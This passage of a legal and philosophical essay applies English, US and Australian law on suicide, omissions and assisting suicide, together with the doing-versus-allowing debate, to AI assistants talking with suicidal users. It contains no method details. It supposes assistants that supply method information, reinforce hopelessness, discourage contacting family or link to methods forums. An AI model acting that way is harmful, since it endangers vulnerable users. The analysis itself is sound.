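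Classifying the withdrawal of treatment as an omission was not enough, because a doctor who neglects a patient also omits to act. The law lords also had to explain why Bland's doctors no longer had a duty to feed him. Lord Mustill said the doctors could treat Bland without his consent only because treatment was in his interests. He reasoned that Bland no longer had an interest in being kept alive once all hope of recovery had gone, so the doctors had neither a justification for invasive treatment nor a duty to provide it. Lord Goff said that withdrawing treatment ultimately differs from killing because it may be consistent with a doctor's duty to the patient, while the law does not regard killing as part of that duty.

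Lord Mustill felt "acute unease" at resting his decision on a distinction between acts and omissions, because he thought that withdrawing food in order to end a life had the same ethical status as ending it by active means. He feared that the decision would emphasise the distortions of a legal structure that was "already both morally and intellectually misshapen". He also complained that the law did not make clear when a duty to act exists, and wanted Parliament to devise consistent rules. Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that some people would find his own conclusion almost irrational.

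Lord Bingham drew on *Bland* for both of his principles in *Pretty*, so Lord Mustill's complaint matters for anyone who wants to extend them. Whether conduct counts as an omission depends partly on who is doing it and what they owe the other person. By analogy, a provider that ends a conversation stops its own help, as the doctor did. An assistant that talks a user out of phoning a sister who has offered to come round is closer to the intruder, even though it has produced only text in both cases.

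The law is simpler when a patient refuses treatment. Lord Goff said in *Bland* that a competent patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment does not commit suicide, and that the doctor who complies does not assist a suicide. The High Court applied the principle in *Re B* (2002), four months after the law lords dismissed Mrs Pretty's appeal. Ms B was paralysed from the neck down and depended on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off, but they were unwilling. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss held that Ms B had the mental capacity to refuse treatment and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors carried out her wishes, and she died the following month.

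Ms B's refusal ended the doctors' duty to ventilate her because continuing would have violated her body. A suicidal user who types "leave me alone" much less clearly releases anyone from a duty to help, because an assistant that replies with concern, or a friend who rings somebody, does not touch the user. An assistant also has only the user's messages from which to judge capacity, whereas the judge in *Re B* heard evidence from psychiatrists.

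### The state's duty to prevent suicide

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life, can require public authorities to act where a stranger would have no duty to. A breach leads to a claim against the authority rather than a criminal conviction.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a man who had become obsessed with a schoolboy wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that police may have to act where they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, but it found no breach on the facts. When the House of Lords considered *Osman* in *Pretty*, Lord Bingham recorded that the duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities.

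*Keenan v United Kingdom* (2001) extended this duty to suicide. Mark Keenan, a mentally ill prisoner, took his own life. The government argued that special considerations apply when a person is a danger to himself, but the judges applied the same test, according to Global Health Rights' summary. They found that prison staff had responded reasonably to a risk that rose and fell. The European Court of Human Rights' *Key Theme* (2025), a guide to its suicide cases, explains that the state has a duty to protect prisoners and conscripts because it has exclusive control over them.

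The Supreme Court went further in *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012). JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation* sets out the facts. Melanie Rabone entered hospital as a voluntary patient after a suicide attempt. She was free in principle to leave, although her doctor thought she should be assessed for detention if she tried to. Staff allowed her home on leave, and she took her own life the next day. The Supreme Court held that the trust had owed her the duty and had breached it. The judgment, published by the National Archives, refers to the known risk, her extreme vulnerability, the responsibility the trust had assumed and its control over her. The Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court goes beyond Strasbourg in right-to-life ruling* reports that Lord Dyson called this area of law "young" and observed that Strasbourg had been tending to expand it.

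A private company does not become a public authority by offering a chatbot. If an NHS trust deployed an assistant for its patients, the trust would presumably still have its own duty, and it might learn of a risk from the assistant's conversations.

### Could a provider owe a duty?

None of these cases concerned software, so how they apply to a provider is open to argument. But a company clearly cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter at common law, so a prosecutor would have to use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. That Act covers duties owed in supplying services, including free ones, but requires a gross breach in which senior management played a substantial part. The duties come from the law of negligence, which bereaved families in the United States have already used to sue providers.

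Anyone arguing that the provider has assumed responsibility would start with how the product behaves. Assistants invite people to confide in them, and some keep a record of earlier conversations. A user who reads that the assistant is there to listen may come to rely on it and tell nobody else. The user may then be in danger and, like Instan's aunt, have only one other party who knows about it.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Instan's aunt could not move, while most users can still ring someone. A provider also has no custody of its users and is not their doctor. In *Evans*, the Court of Appeal thought it might well be disputed whether a doctor on holiday who answers a casual question over a drink owes any duty. A general-purpose assistant resembles that doctor at most. A company that sells an assistant as mental-health support, and encourages people to return to it in a crisis,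 will find it much harder to deny that it assumed responsibility.

It is settled that knowing someone is in danger does not by itself create a duty to help them. A stranger who watches a child drown is not liable, even though he knows the child is in danger. OpenAI's monitoring may identify a user at serious risk, but under Article 2 knowledge creates a duty only for public authorities, and chiefly where they are responsible for the person or have control over them. A duty based on detection would also have a practical problem, because providers could avoid it by not monitoring users. *Evans* partly addresses this, since someone who has contributed to a danger is responsible for what they ought to have known, and deliberate ignorance would not protect them.

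The best argument for a duty is that the provider made things worse. Suppose the assistant gave the user method information, or spent an hour agreeing that life would not improve, and then answered a further question with a bare refusal. On the reasoning in *Miller* and *Evans*, the provider has contributed to a danger and must take reasonable steps to reduce it. A court might answer that Evans supplied a dangerous drug, which is a more definite contribution than words, and that under *Kennedy* an adult's free and informed decision is the adult's own. But *Kennedy* allows exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or deceived. The main dispute would probably be whether a suicidal adult is vulnerable in this sense.

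Providers often don't know who or where a user is. That limits what a duty could require of them, but it doesn't justify having no duty. Miller had no means of putting out the fire but was still expected to call someone. A provider can keep the conversation open, give a helpline number, and alert a contact if the user has nominated one.

The prosecution would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that steps like these would have prevented the death. After *Broughton*, that may be harder than establishing the duty. In a civil claim, the family would have to show only that the steps would more likely than not have prevented the death.

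## Does giving information count as assisting?

Mr Pretty would have helped his wife in person, and the men in *Brown* injured one another directly. An assistant that answers a question supplies only words, usually to a stranger. The main English decision on that kind of help is *Attorney-General v Able* (1983), in which Mr Justice Woolf considered whether a society broke the law by selling its members a booklet about how to end their lives. An assistant's position is much closer to the society's than to that of anyone in *Pretty* or *Brown*.

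### The society's booklet

The Voluntary Euthanasia Society, at one time called Exit, campaigned to change the law. In 1979 its committee asked the 2,000 members whether they would like a booklet describing methods of suicide, and they were overwhelmingly in favour. Two senior barristers then gave the committee conflicting opinions about the risk of prosecution, and it decided not to publish. By October 1980 the society had 10,000 members, who appointed a new committee pledged to publish the booklet. The society began distributing it in June 1981.

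As a precaution, the committee charged £6 a copy and sold the booklet only to people aged 25 or over who had been members for at least three months. In the booklet, it asked readers to keep their copy secure, show it to nobody, and destroy or return it before ending their lives. The committee accepted that some copies might still reach people acting on impulse, but thought the misery of a larger number of people suffering against their will outweighed this risk.

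By November 1982 the society had sold 8,300 copies of the booklet. Police forces reported 15 suicides linked to it over about 18 months, and 19 in which documents showed that the person had belonged to the society or written to it. There may have been more, since the committee had asked readers to get rid of their copies. One of the dead was a 22-year-old man, too young to buy the booklet under the society's rules. He died in July 1981, weeks after distribution began, and he had a copy in his room.

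These figures don't show how many of the people would otherwise have lived. Woolf still thought any reasonably intelligent reader should see that the booklet would, in many cases, help people take their lives when they might not otherwise have done so. A doctor who gave evidence for the society said the booklet would not cause "a significant increase" in suicides. Woolf noticed that someone, presumably the doctor, had added those words by hand, and inferred that the doctor expected some increase.

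A note on the booklet's inside page asked whether the reader had rung Samaritans. The next several pages gave reasons to reconsider and advised waiting for months if possible and looking for medical or other help. The booklet then described methods clearly and in reasonable detail. Woolf called the contents balanced and thought them hard to improve on, if such a booklet was lawful at all. An assistant that gives a helpline number, urges the user to wait and then answers the question follows the same pattern in a shorter form.

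### Woolf's three requirements

The Attorney-General accepted that the committee members were respectable people acting on genuine beliefs. He asked the High Court to declare that distributing the booklet was unlawful, rather than prosecuting them. Section 2 of the Suicide Act then punished anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" another person's suicide. Parliament had taken those words from the law on accessories, people who help someone else commit a crime. Suicide was no longer a crime, so the helper had become the principal offender, but Woolf still used the accessory rules to decide what counted as help.

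He held that supplying the booklet could be an offence if the prosecution proved three things:

1. The supplier intended someone contemplating suicide to use the booklet, and intended its contents to assist or encourage that person.
2. While still having that intention, the supplier distributed the booklet to such a person, who read it.
3. Reading it assisted or encouraged that person to take their own life or to attempt to. Without this, the supplier could be guilty only of an attempt.

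Whether supplying the booklet is an offence therefore depends on the supplier's intent. Someone who distributes an article in the ordinary course of business, knowing that a few customers might use it to end their lives, commits no offence because they don't intend to help them. But a supplier can intend to help without wanting anybody to die. Woolf declined to follow an 1862 case in which a man had obtained the means of suicide for a woman who was threatening to kill herself. The judges acquitted him of being an accessory, partly because he may have hoped that she would change her mind. On Woolf's approach, a helper who explains a method while hoping that the person won't use it could still be guilty.

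In Woolf's simple example of a guilty supplier, a member writes that they want the booklet because they intend to kill themselves, and the person who posts it knows what the letter said. Most members gave no such explanation, so whoever filled the order could not tell whether they wanted the booklet for research, general information or suicide. Woolf found this the most difficult part of the case. He decided that a supplier could be guilty without knowing the particular reader's state of mind, as long as the supplier intended to assist those readers who were contemplating suicide and decided to go through with it.

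In the late-night conversation described earlier, the user's first message is equivalent to the letter, and the model receives it before replying. The same question from someone who has disclosed nothing is more like an order from an unknown member, and might come from a novelist or a nurse. But the society had written its booklet for people considering suicide, so its intentions towards them were fairly easy to infer. The provider of a general-purpose assistant does not build it for those readers in particular, and is more like the ordinary distributor, or the librarian in the earlier example, until something in the conversation reveals the danger.

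Under Woolf's test, a provider that carelessly gave method information to an unknown user would probably commit no offence. That does not make the reply acceptable, because the test was designed to decide whom to punish, and a reader who is contemplating suicide gets the same help whether the supplier is careless or deliberate.

Woolf also rejected two common excuses for answering, that the person would have attempted suicide anyway and that the information is already in the public domain. He explained how information can encourage as well as assist: "Ignorance as to how to commit suicide must by itself be a deterrent." Fear of surviving an attempt with serious injuries is another deterrent, so a booklet that seems to reduce that risk may remove some of the reader's reluctance. Woolf inferred this from the booklet's contents rather than from research, but it explains why a reply that contains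 no words of encouragement might still encourage someone.

The supplier had given no assistance, however, if the booklet put the reader off suicide, and a supply made long before an attempt might not be sufficiently connected to it. Woolf also accepted that in exceptional circumstances there might be no offence even if all three requirements were met. Because the possible situations varied so much, he could find no wording for a declaration that would not also treat some innocent supplies as criminal, and he refused to make one for either side. His account of the law was therefore guidance from a single judge. He hoped that an appeal would clarify it, and said that otherwise only Parliament could.

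According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, the acting Director of Public Prosecutions took the guidance in *Able* into account in 1991 when he considered a complaint about a how-to book on general sale. He found no grounds for proceeding against the publishers or distributors. The Attorney-General told the Commons that it was for the police to investigate any particular supply of the book that might be an offence. So in practice, someone who gave a copy to a suicidal friend might face an investigation, even though a publisher could sell the book to unknown readers.

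### Putting people in touch

A person can also assist a suicide without explaining anything. Nicholas Reed, a former secretary of the same society, had put people who wanted to die in touch with a man named Lyons, who could help them. In *R v Reed* (1982), as Woolf recounts, nobody disputed that Reed had made these introductions, only what he meant to achieve by them. He said he wanted to comfort people who were suffering, and the prosecution said he wanted to bring about their suicides. The jury convicted him, and the Court of Appeal left the convictions in place.

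Much of a good assistant's help for a suicidal user is also referral, to a helpline, a doctor or a friend. *Reed* shows that it matters where a referral leads and what it is for. If an assistant searched the web for a user and returned a link to a forum where strangers discuss methods, it would not have written any method information itself, but its reply would do much the same for the user as Reed's introductions did.

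Reed complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then decided whether cases could go to the Strasbourg court. He relied partly on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to impart information. In *R v United Kingdom* (1983), the Commission accepted that his conviction had interfered with this freedom. It considered the interference justified despite Reed's apparently good intentions, because a state may use the criminal law to protect life, especially the lives of people vulnerable through age or infirmity. The Commission also rejected his claim under Article 8, reasoning that assisting someone else's suicide was not part of his private life.

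The decision establishes that a ban on assisting suicide can be compatible with freedom of expression even when the assistance consists of information. It gives less support for restricting publications, because Reed dealt with particular people he knew were suicidal. A ban on general discussion of suicide would need a separate justification.

### The offence since 2010

Parliament rewrote section 2 through the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, with effect from 1 February 2010. The offence no longer requires a suicide or an attempted suicide, so Woolf's third requirement no longer applies. Under the old law, a supplier whose reader was never helped could be guilty only of attempting the offence, but that supplier can now be guilty of the full offence.

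The new sections 2A and 2B extend the offence in ways that apply well to conversations. Under section 2A, an act that could not have helped still counts if it would have helped had the facts been as the accused believed. A person who gives false information, believing it to be accurate, can therefore be guilty. By analogy, an assistant's reply does not become acceptable because the method information in it is wrong, and acting on that information may still hurt the user.

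Section 2B provides that an act includes a course of conduct, so a prosecutor can rely on a series of messages even if no single one would have been enough. Similarly, an assistant could answer several narrow questions over an evening, each harmless on its own, and end up giving the user information it would have refused to give if asked directly. A provider that checks only the latest message would miss this.

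The capability part of the offence is a more useful guide than the intent part. Whether a reply is capable of helping someone to die depends on its content and on what the user has said, so a provider can check this before releasing the reply. Intent is harder to apply, because it is doubtful that a model can have intent, or that it is "a person" whom somebody could arrange to act under section 2A.

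The current law is also slightly unclear about how much intent it requires from someone who writes for the public. Under the CPS policy, a person responsible for a website promoting suicide may commit the offence if they intend that one or more readers will take their lives or attempt to. Woolf had required only an intention to help those readers who decided to do so. The two statements are compatible, because the policy describes one way of committing the offence and not necessarily the only one, but a cautious publisher would follow Woolf.

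### Who is likely to be prosecuted

A person who commits the offence may still not be prosecuted. Under the policy the Director published after *Purdy*, prosecutors first ask whether the evidence is sufficient, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The CPS lists 16 factors in favour of prosecution and six against. Prosecutors weigh these factors, and one may outweigh several others.

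Four consecutive factors in favour, numbered 10 to 13, would apply strikingly often if a commercial assistant's reply were judged as a person's act.

| Factor in favour of prosecution | A paid assistant that supplies method information |
|---|---|
| 10. The victim was physically able to do what the suspect did for them | Most users could have searched for the information themselves |
| 11. The suspect did not know the victim and gave specific information, for example through a website or publication | The user is a stranger and the reply is specific |
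| 12. The suspect helped more than one victim, and the victims did not know each other | The same model answers very many unconnected people |
| 13. The victim, or someone close to them, paid the suspect for the help | Some users pay a subscription |

The comparison has limits. A subscription pays for a general service, whereas factor 13 concerns payment for the encouragement or assistance itself. Factor 10 seems to have been written with people like Diane Pretty in mind, who need help because they cannot act alone. It still goes further than *Able* against the excuse that the user could have found the information elsewhere. In *Able*, Woolf held only that this was no defence, but under the policy a victim's ability to act without the help counts towards prosecution.

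The factors against prosecution fit a quite different person, such as a husband who acts wholly from compassion, has tried to dissuade his wife, and helps reluctantly because she is determined. A victim's "voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision" also counts against prosecution, but prosecutors should not rely on it if their only evidence of it is the word of a suspect they doubt. A language model would have similar difficulty relying on a user's assurance that they have made up their mind.

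A chatbot might try to dissuade the user before giving the information. If a person did this, it might count against prosecuting them, but it would not undo the offence. The policy also gives no immunity in advance, a point the Director had insisted on to Mrs Pretty.

Paragraph 35 of the policy fully exempts people who only explain the law. An assistant can therefore tell a user what section 2 provides, or why Mrs Pretty lost, without coming close to committing the offence. A user who asks about the law may also be at risk, so it can be right to ask about their safety as well as answer the question. But a filter that blocked every message containing the word "suicide" would withhold information that the law allows people to give.

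### Self-harm without a wish to die

The Suicide Act offence does not apply when someone helps another person to injure themselves without meaning to help them die. Parliament filled part of this gap with section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 (*Part 10 Communications offences*), which has applied since 31 January 2024, according to the law firm VHS Fletchers in *Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm*. Like the Suicide Act offence, it requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting and an intention to encourage or assist. The maximum sentence is five years.

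In England and Wales, the section 184 offence applies only to self-harm that amounts to grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury. According to *Part 10 Communications offences*, this includes repeated acts that together reach that level. Helping a willing adult inflict actual bodily harm on themselves is not a section 184 offence, although under *Brown* inflicting the same injury on them would usually be a crime. A provider that used the offence as its threshold would therefore let its assistant help with many injuries that matter a great deal to the user and their family.

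The high threshold is meant to protect vulnerable people and has little to do with how harmful the lesser injuries are. UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) to the Crime and Policing Bill refer to a 2021 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Commission wanted a narrow offence so that the law would not criminalise vulnerable people who share their experience of self-harm, or those who support them. This is a good reason for an assistant to keep talking to users who mention self-harm, but not a reason to give them method information.

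Section 184 covers nearly every kind of communication, including speech. The sender need not have written the material, so forwarding another person's message can be enough. Content reached directly through a link in a message counts as part of the communication. If an assistant that cites web pages were judged as a person, it could not avoid responsibility by linking to the harmful part instead of stating it.

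Under subsection (13), "act" includes an omission, but only for the purpose of defining serious self-harm. Failing to do something can therefore count as self-harm, and someone who sends a message urging a person at risk to harm themselves in this way can be guilty. The sender must still have communicated something, and the list of acts that can amount to the offence does not include staying silent or refusing to answer.

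The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will replace this offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a broader one that also covers physical help. Section 135 defines the helper's act as any conduct "except conduct consisting only of one or more omissions," which distinguishes assisting from declining more clearly than any of the other statutes. A friend who says no and walks away could not commit the new offence. But because of the word "only", someone who gave half an answer and deliberately left out the part that would have kept the other person safe could still be convicted. The exclusion does not apply to manslaughter, for which a person who had a duty to act may still be liable.

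Section 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repeals section 184, but the official text marks it as prospective, so it is not yet in force and section 184 remains the law for now. Under the Act's commencement rules, both new sections cannot take effect until ministers, or the Department of Justice in Northern Ireland, set a date. Powell reported in *MOJ circular* on 9 November 2026 that several other offences in the Act had started, and these were not among them.

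Both versions protect a company that only provides the internet service used to send a message. It is unsettled whether this protection would cover a provider whose own model composed the message.

Some charities worried that the new offence would catch the advice they give. In March 2026 Lord Addington proposed an amendment requiring the government to consult them and issue guidance. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that support services were safe because the offence requires both intent and an act capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She added that prosecutors were already using section 184 and, as far as the government knew, had not struggled to decide what to do in any case involving therapeutic support. Lord Addington withdrew the amendment.

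Her answer is reassuring about people who staff a helpline, because their purpose is usually plain. It would be less reassuring to a charity that deployed an assistant. If the assistant mistakenly gave a caller information about self-harm methods, the charity's good intentions would probably protect it from conviction, but the caller could still come to harm.

### The user's own choice

A defender of the assistant might say that the user is an adult who decided freely, so nobody else is responsible for the result. The House of Lords accepted a version of this argument in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, the 2007 drug-supply case mentioned earlier, when it quashed Simon Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. Kennedy had prepared a dose of an illegal drug for a man living in the same hostel, who took it himself and died.

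Lord Bingham explained that the criminal law generally assumes that people have free will. He quoted the academic lawyer Glanville Williams, who had observed that urging someone to do something can make them much more likely to do it without causing it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Kennedy had therefore not killed the person who took the drug, although he had committed a crime by supplying it.

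Under the law of homicide alone, a person who explained a method to a competent adult would usually escape liability for the same reason. The offence of assisting suicide exists to deal with that situation. It punishes people for helping or encouraging, whatever the other person then decides, and it presupposes that the victim chooses freely. Under section 2(2) of the *Suicide Act 1961*, a jury trying someone for murder or manslaughter may convict them of assisting instead if it finds that the deceased died by suicide and the accused assisted or encouraged it.

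Woolf had made a similar distinction in *Able*. "Procuring" a suicide meant bringing it about, while "aiding" one required only actual assistance, so help could count as aiding even if the reader would have acted anyway. In 2009 Parliament moved even further from causation by making the offence apply whether or not anyone died.

*Kennedy* and *Able* can therefore both apply to the same conversation. The user's decision may mean that the supplier of the information did not cause the death, but the supplier may still be guilty of assisting the suicide. A provider's argument that its assistant did not cause a user's death may be a good defence to homicide, but it does not settle whether the reply assisted the suicide.

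### Minnesota and Australia

In English law, encouraging and assisting suicide are two ways of committing one offence. The Supreme Court of Minnesota distinguished between them in *State v Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman. He befriended people considering suicide, encouraged them to kill themselves and gave them information about methods. Two of them died, a man in England and a student in Canada. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide.

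The court struck down the ban on advising and encouraging because it also covered people who merely express support for suicide, an opinion the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The exception for speech that forms part of a crime did not apply, since suicide was not a crime. But the court upheld the ban on assisting, which it took to mean giving a person what they need to die. It held that words alone can do this, for example when someone gives instruction in suicide methods. The case went back to the trial court, which convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide and attempting to assist the student's. In 2015 an appeal court upheld the conviction concerning the man but reversed the other for lack of evidence.

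The ruling strongly supports treating method information as assistance, because it came from judges who were otherwise protecting speech. It gives much less support for criminalizing encouragement. But the constitutional protection limits what the state may punish, so a company can still train its assistant not to tell a suicidal user that they would be better off dead.

An Australian case tested whether the information is still forbidden when the death would be lawful. Victoria has allowed doctors to help some terminally ill people to die since 2019. Nick Carr, a Melbourne doctor, wanted to hold some of the required consultations by telephone or video, which would have spared very ill patients a journey. A federal law makes it an offence to use such services to counsel or incite suicide, or to give instruction in a particular method, with the intention that somebody will use the material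 for that purpose. In *Carr v Attorney-General* (2023), he asked the Federal Court to declare that assisted dying under the Victorian scheme was not "suicide" under that law.

Justice Abraham ruled against him. She gave "suicide" its ordinary meaning, intentionally ending one's own life, which includes a death that state law permits. A doctor could therefore give a patient certain instructions in the consulting room but might commit a federal offence by giving them over the telephone. She distinguished these instructions from general information about the scheme, because the offence depends on what the material contains and what the sender intends.

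The result is awkward, because it is hard to believe that a doctor a dying patient knows poses more risk to them on a video call than in person. The ruling depended on the wording of a federal statute, so it does not show that remote instruction is wrong in itself. But it gives an assistant a reply to a user who says that assisted dying is legal where they live and asks how it is done. Victorian law made an exception for doctors who had followed a long procedure with a patient they had assessed, and even those doctors could not rely on it when they gave the instructions online.

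## Is there a moral difference between harming, enabling harm and allowing it?

English law distinguishes between explaining a suicide method to someone and doing nothing to stop them, but Lord Mustill complained in *Bland* that a similar distinction in medicine had little moral basis. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, or at least harder to justify.

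### Starting a harm and letting one run

Much of the debate goes back to Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which describes two kinds of allowing. A person *forbears to prevent* a harm when they could stop events already under way but do not, as when they let someone walk into a trap without warning. A person *enables* an outcome when they remove an obstacle to it, as when they pull out a plug and let the water flow. Whether someone allows an outcome does not depend simply on whether they moved. For example, an actor who fails to turn up does nothing, but spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

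Foot connected this distinction with two kinds of duty. We have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, she observed that hardly anyone thinks it as bad to withhold a donation to Oxfam to buy a winter coat as to murder somebody for the money to buy one.

Two of her examples in that essay illustrate the distinction. In Rescue I, people in a jeep are hurrying to save five others from the tide when they hear of one more person in danger elsewhere. They cannot save everyone, so they leave him to die. In Rescue II, a man lies trapped on the narrow road ahead, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases, five people live and one dies if they carry on, but most people think they may do so only in the first. Foot explained that driving over the man would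 start a fatal sequence, while leaving the other man only allows one to continue. The man on the road has a right not to be interfered with, while the other has at most a right to their help. Interfering with someone typically requires a stronger justification than withholding help.

Letting people die can still be wrong. Foot thought that we often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and that people without such a duty may still show a gross lack of charity if they fail to help.

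### The drowning child

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary.

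Smith and Jones have the same motive and aim, and differ only in that Smith kills while Jones lets someone die. Rachels thought that nobody would judge Jones less harshly or accept "I only let him die" as a defence. In his view, killings usually seem worse because murderers usually have worse motives than doctors who stop treatment. He also argued that a doctor who lets a patient die does something, just as a person can insult someone by not shaking their hand.

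Foot replied that Jones had a positive duty to save the child, and that breaking it was as bad as breaking the negative duty not to kill. The two duties can be equally important in the bathroom case even though they are not in the rescue cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Shelly Kagan made the more general point that Rachels's argument assumes that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases can make none in any other. Scott Hill objected that Rachels's two cases do not match, because Jones could choose between killing the child and letting him die, while Smith never had the second option.

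I think these replies refute the general conclusion, but not a narrower one. If someone could easily have prevented a death and had no good reason not to, it is no excuse that they only let it happen.

### Counting the alternatives

Jonathan Bennett tried to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and concluded that it has no moral weight of its own. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if most of the ways a person could have behaved at the time would have avoided the harm, the person's connection with it is positive, which is roughly what we mean by doing harm. If most would have led to the harm anyway, the connection is negative. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else they could have done would have spared it. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car lets it die, because almost anything else they could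 have done would also have left it there.

Put like this, the distinction looks morally trivial, since it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter. Bennett thought killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. If killing and letting die are equally easy to avoid and nothing else differs, they are equally bad.

Bennett's critics produced cases that his counting gets wrong. Quinn imagined that any movement Henry makes will set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most of the things Henry could do would kill Bill, so by Bennett's count Henry merely allows the death when he waves an arm. Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an assassin with a second gunman behind him, ready to fire if he hesitates. The victim will die almost whatever the assassin does, but if the assassin shoots, he plainly kills the victim. These examples damage Bennett's definition, but not his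 point that letting a harm happen is worse when preventing it would have been easy.

### What belongs to a person

Warren Quinn (1989), by contrast, argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, and he based this view on rights. His argument, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns what makes a person's body their own. On his account, if others may injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over what happens to his body, and it belongs in effect to the community. His body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of other people.

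Quinn could answer Rachels because his claim was about justification rather than blame. The police may enter a home without permission for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen's entry, so the right to keep the police out is easier to override. But an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's. In the same way, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally to blame.

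Howard-Snyder thought this "a funny sort of defense" because it did not explain what was special about rights against interference. Morality could also give people a say by protecting the upper half of the body more strongly than the lower half. Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) tried to supply the missing explanation with the idea of *imposition*, where one person's behaviour or needs intrude on what belongs to another.

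Woollard argued that nothing really belongs to a person without some protection against two kinds of imposition. The first is being harmed by someone, when a sequence of events leads from that person's behaviour to the victim's body or belongings. The second is being required to prevent every harm one could, which would put one's own body and belongings at the service of anyone in need. Morality must therefore restrict doing harm and also permit people to allow some harm. Neither protection is absolute. A car still belongs to its owner even if she has to use it to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital.

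This is a better defence than Quinn's because it explains why the line falls where it does. It also explains that the permission to allow harm exists to protect the life and resources of the person who would otherwise have to help. The permission should therefore weaken as helping becomes less of a burden.

### Enabling, and telling someone how

Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man called Victor, and a parked car will stop it. Bob, who has a snake bite and needs to reach hospital, drives the car away. Woollard holds that Bob allows the harm if the car is his own, because he is declining to let Victor use it. If the car is Victor's, Bob does harm, because he has taken away Victor's own protection.

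Quinn and Bennett counted every removal of a barrier to harm as doing harm, while Foot counted enabling harm as a kind of allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a third category. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) describes their three cases. Sue does harm if she pushes a cart that rolls down a hill and injures Bill. She allows harm if the cart is already rolling and she does not put a rock in its way. She enables harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped it, because she has acted but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland conclude that people should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

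This account of a complete causal process relies mainly on energy, so it fits cases involving carts better than it fits conversation. Woollard objects that a registrar who pronounces a couple married also brings something about with words. So the fact that an explanation consists only of words doesn't settle whether giving it counts as harming, enabling harm or allowing it.

In one example, a man plans to hurt himself, but his sister has locked away what he would need. A neighbour tells him where she keeps the key. The neighbour's information removes an obstacle to the plan, so this is enabling in Foot's original sense. On Woollard's account, it would also matter who that protection belonged to. If the man had asked his sister to lock the things away to keep him safe on bad nights, the neighbour has undone the man's own precaution. But the man is now asking for the key, and it is not obvious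 which of his two requests should count.

In the second example, a woman wants to die but doesn't know how, and an acquaintance explains a method. There is no lock here, and the acquaintance gives her a means she lacked. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, counts providing a means as enabling too. In one of its cases, a person lends a friend a car for an illegal race, and the friend injures a pedestrian. Foot's examples of enabling also include giving someone money and so allowing him to get back on his feet. We could even describe the woman's ignorance as the obstacle, much as Woolf did in *Able* when he called ignorance a deterrent.

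Whether information removes an obstacle or adds a means therefore depends partly on how we describe it. Whether a plan already existed seems more important. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot's classification, accepts that removing a barrier is doing harm when there was no threat until the agent acted. If the woman had only a vague wish to die, and the acquaintance's explanation turned it into a plan, the acquaintance helped to start the threat to her life rather than let an existing one continue.

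Encouragement is harder to treat as enabling. Foot counted *sustaining* a harmful sequence, or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm. A friend who spends an evening agreeing that life will not improve may sustain an impulse that would have passed by morning. Bazargan-Forward also distinguishes motivating a person from enabling them, and suspects that the difference matters morally, but does not settle the question.

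The acquaintance might say that the woman would have found the information anyway. Howard-Snyder discussed a similar excuse in the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while his colleague Hans waits to do the same if Franz is ill. Hans's readiness does not reduce Franz's guilt. Franz did the harm himself, so the example cannot show exactly how much an enabler is to blame, but it shows that having a willing substitute is a poor excuse.

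### When the person harmed is the one who chooses

Smith's cousin, Victor and the pedestrian did not agree to what happened to them. A person who harms themselves is both the victim and the one who acts, and may have asked for help. Bazargan-Forward quotes a principle from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. Bazargan-Forward argues that the person who lent the car is still accountable to the pedestrian. But if the driver had understood the risk and only she had been hurt, she would have much less to complain about.

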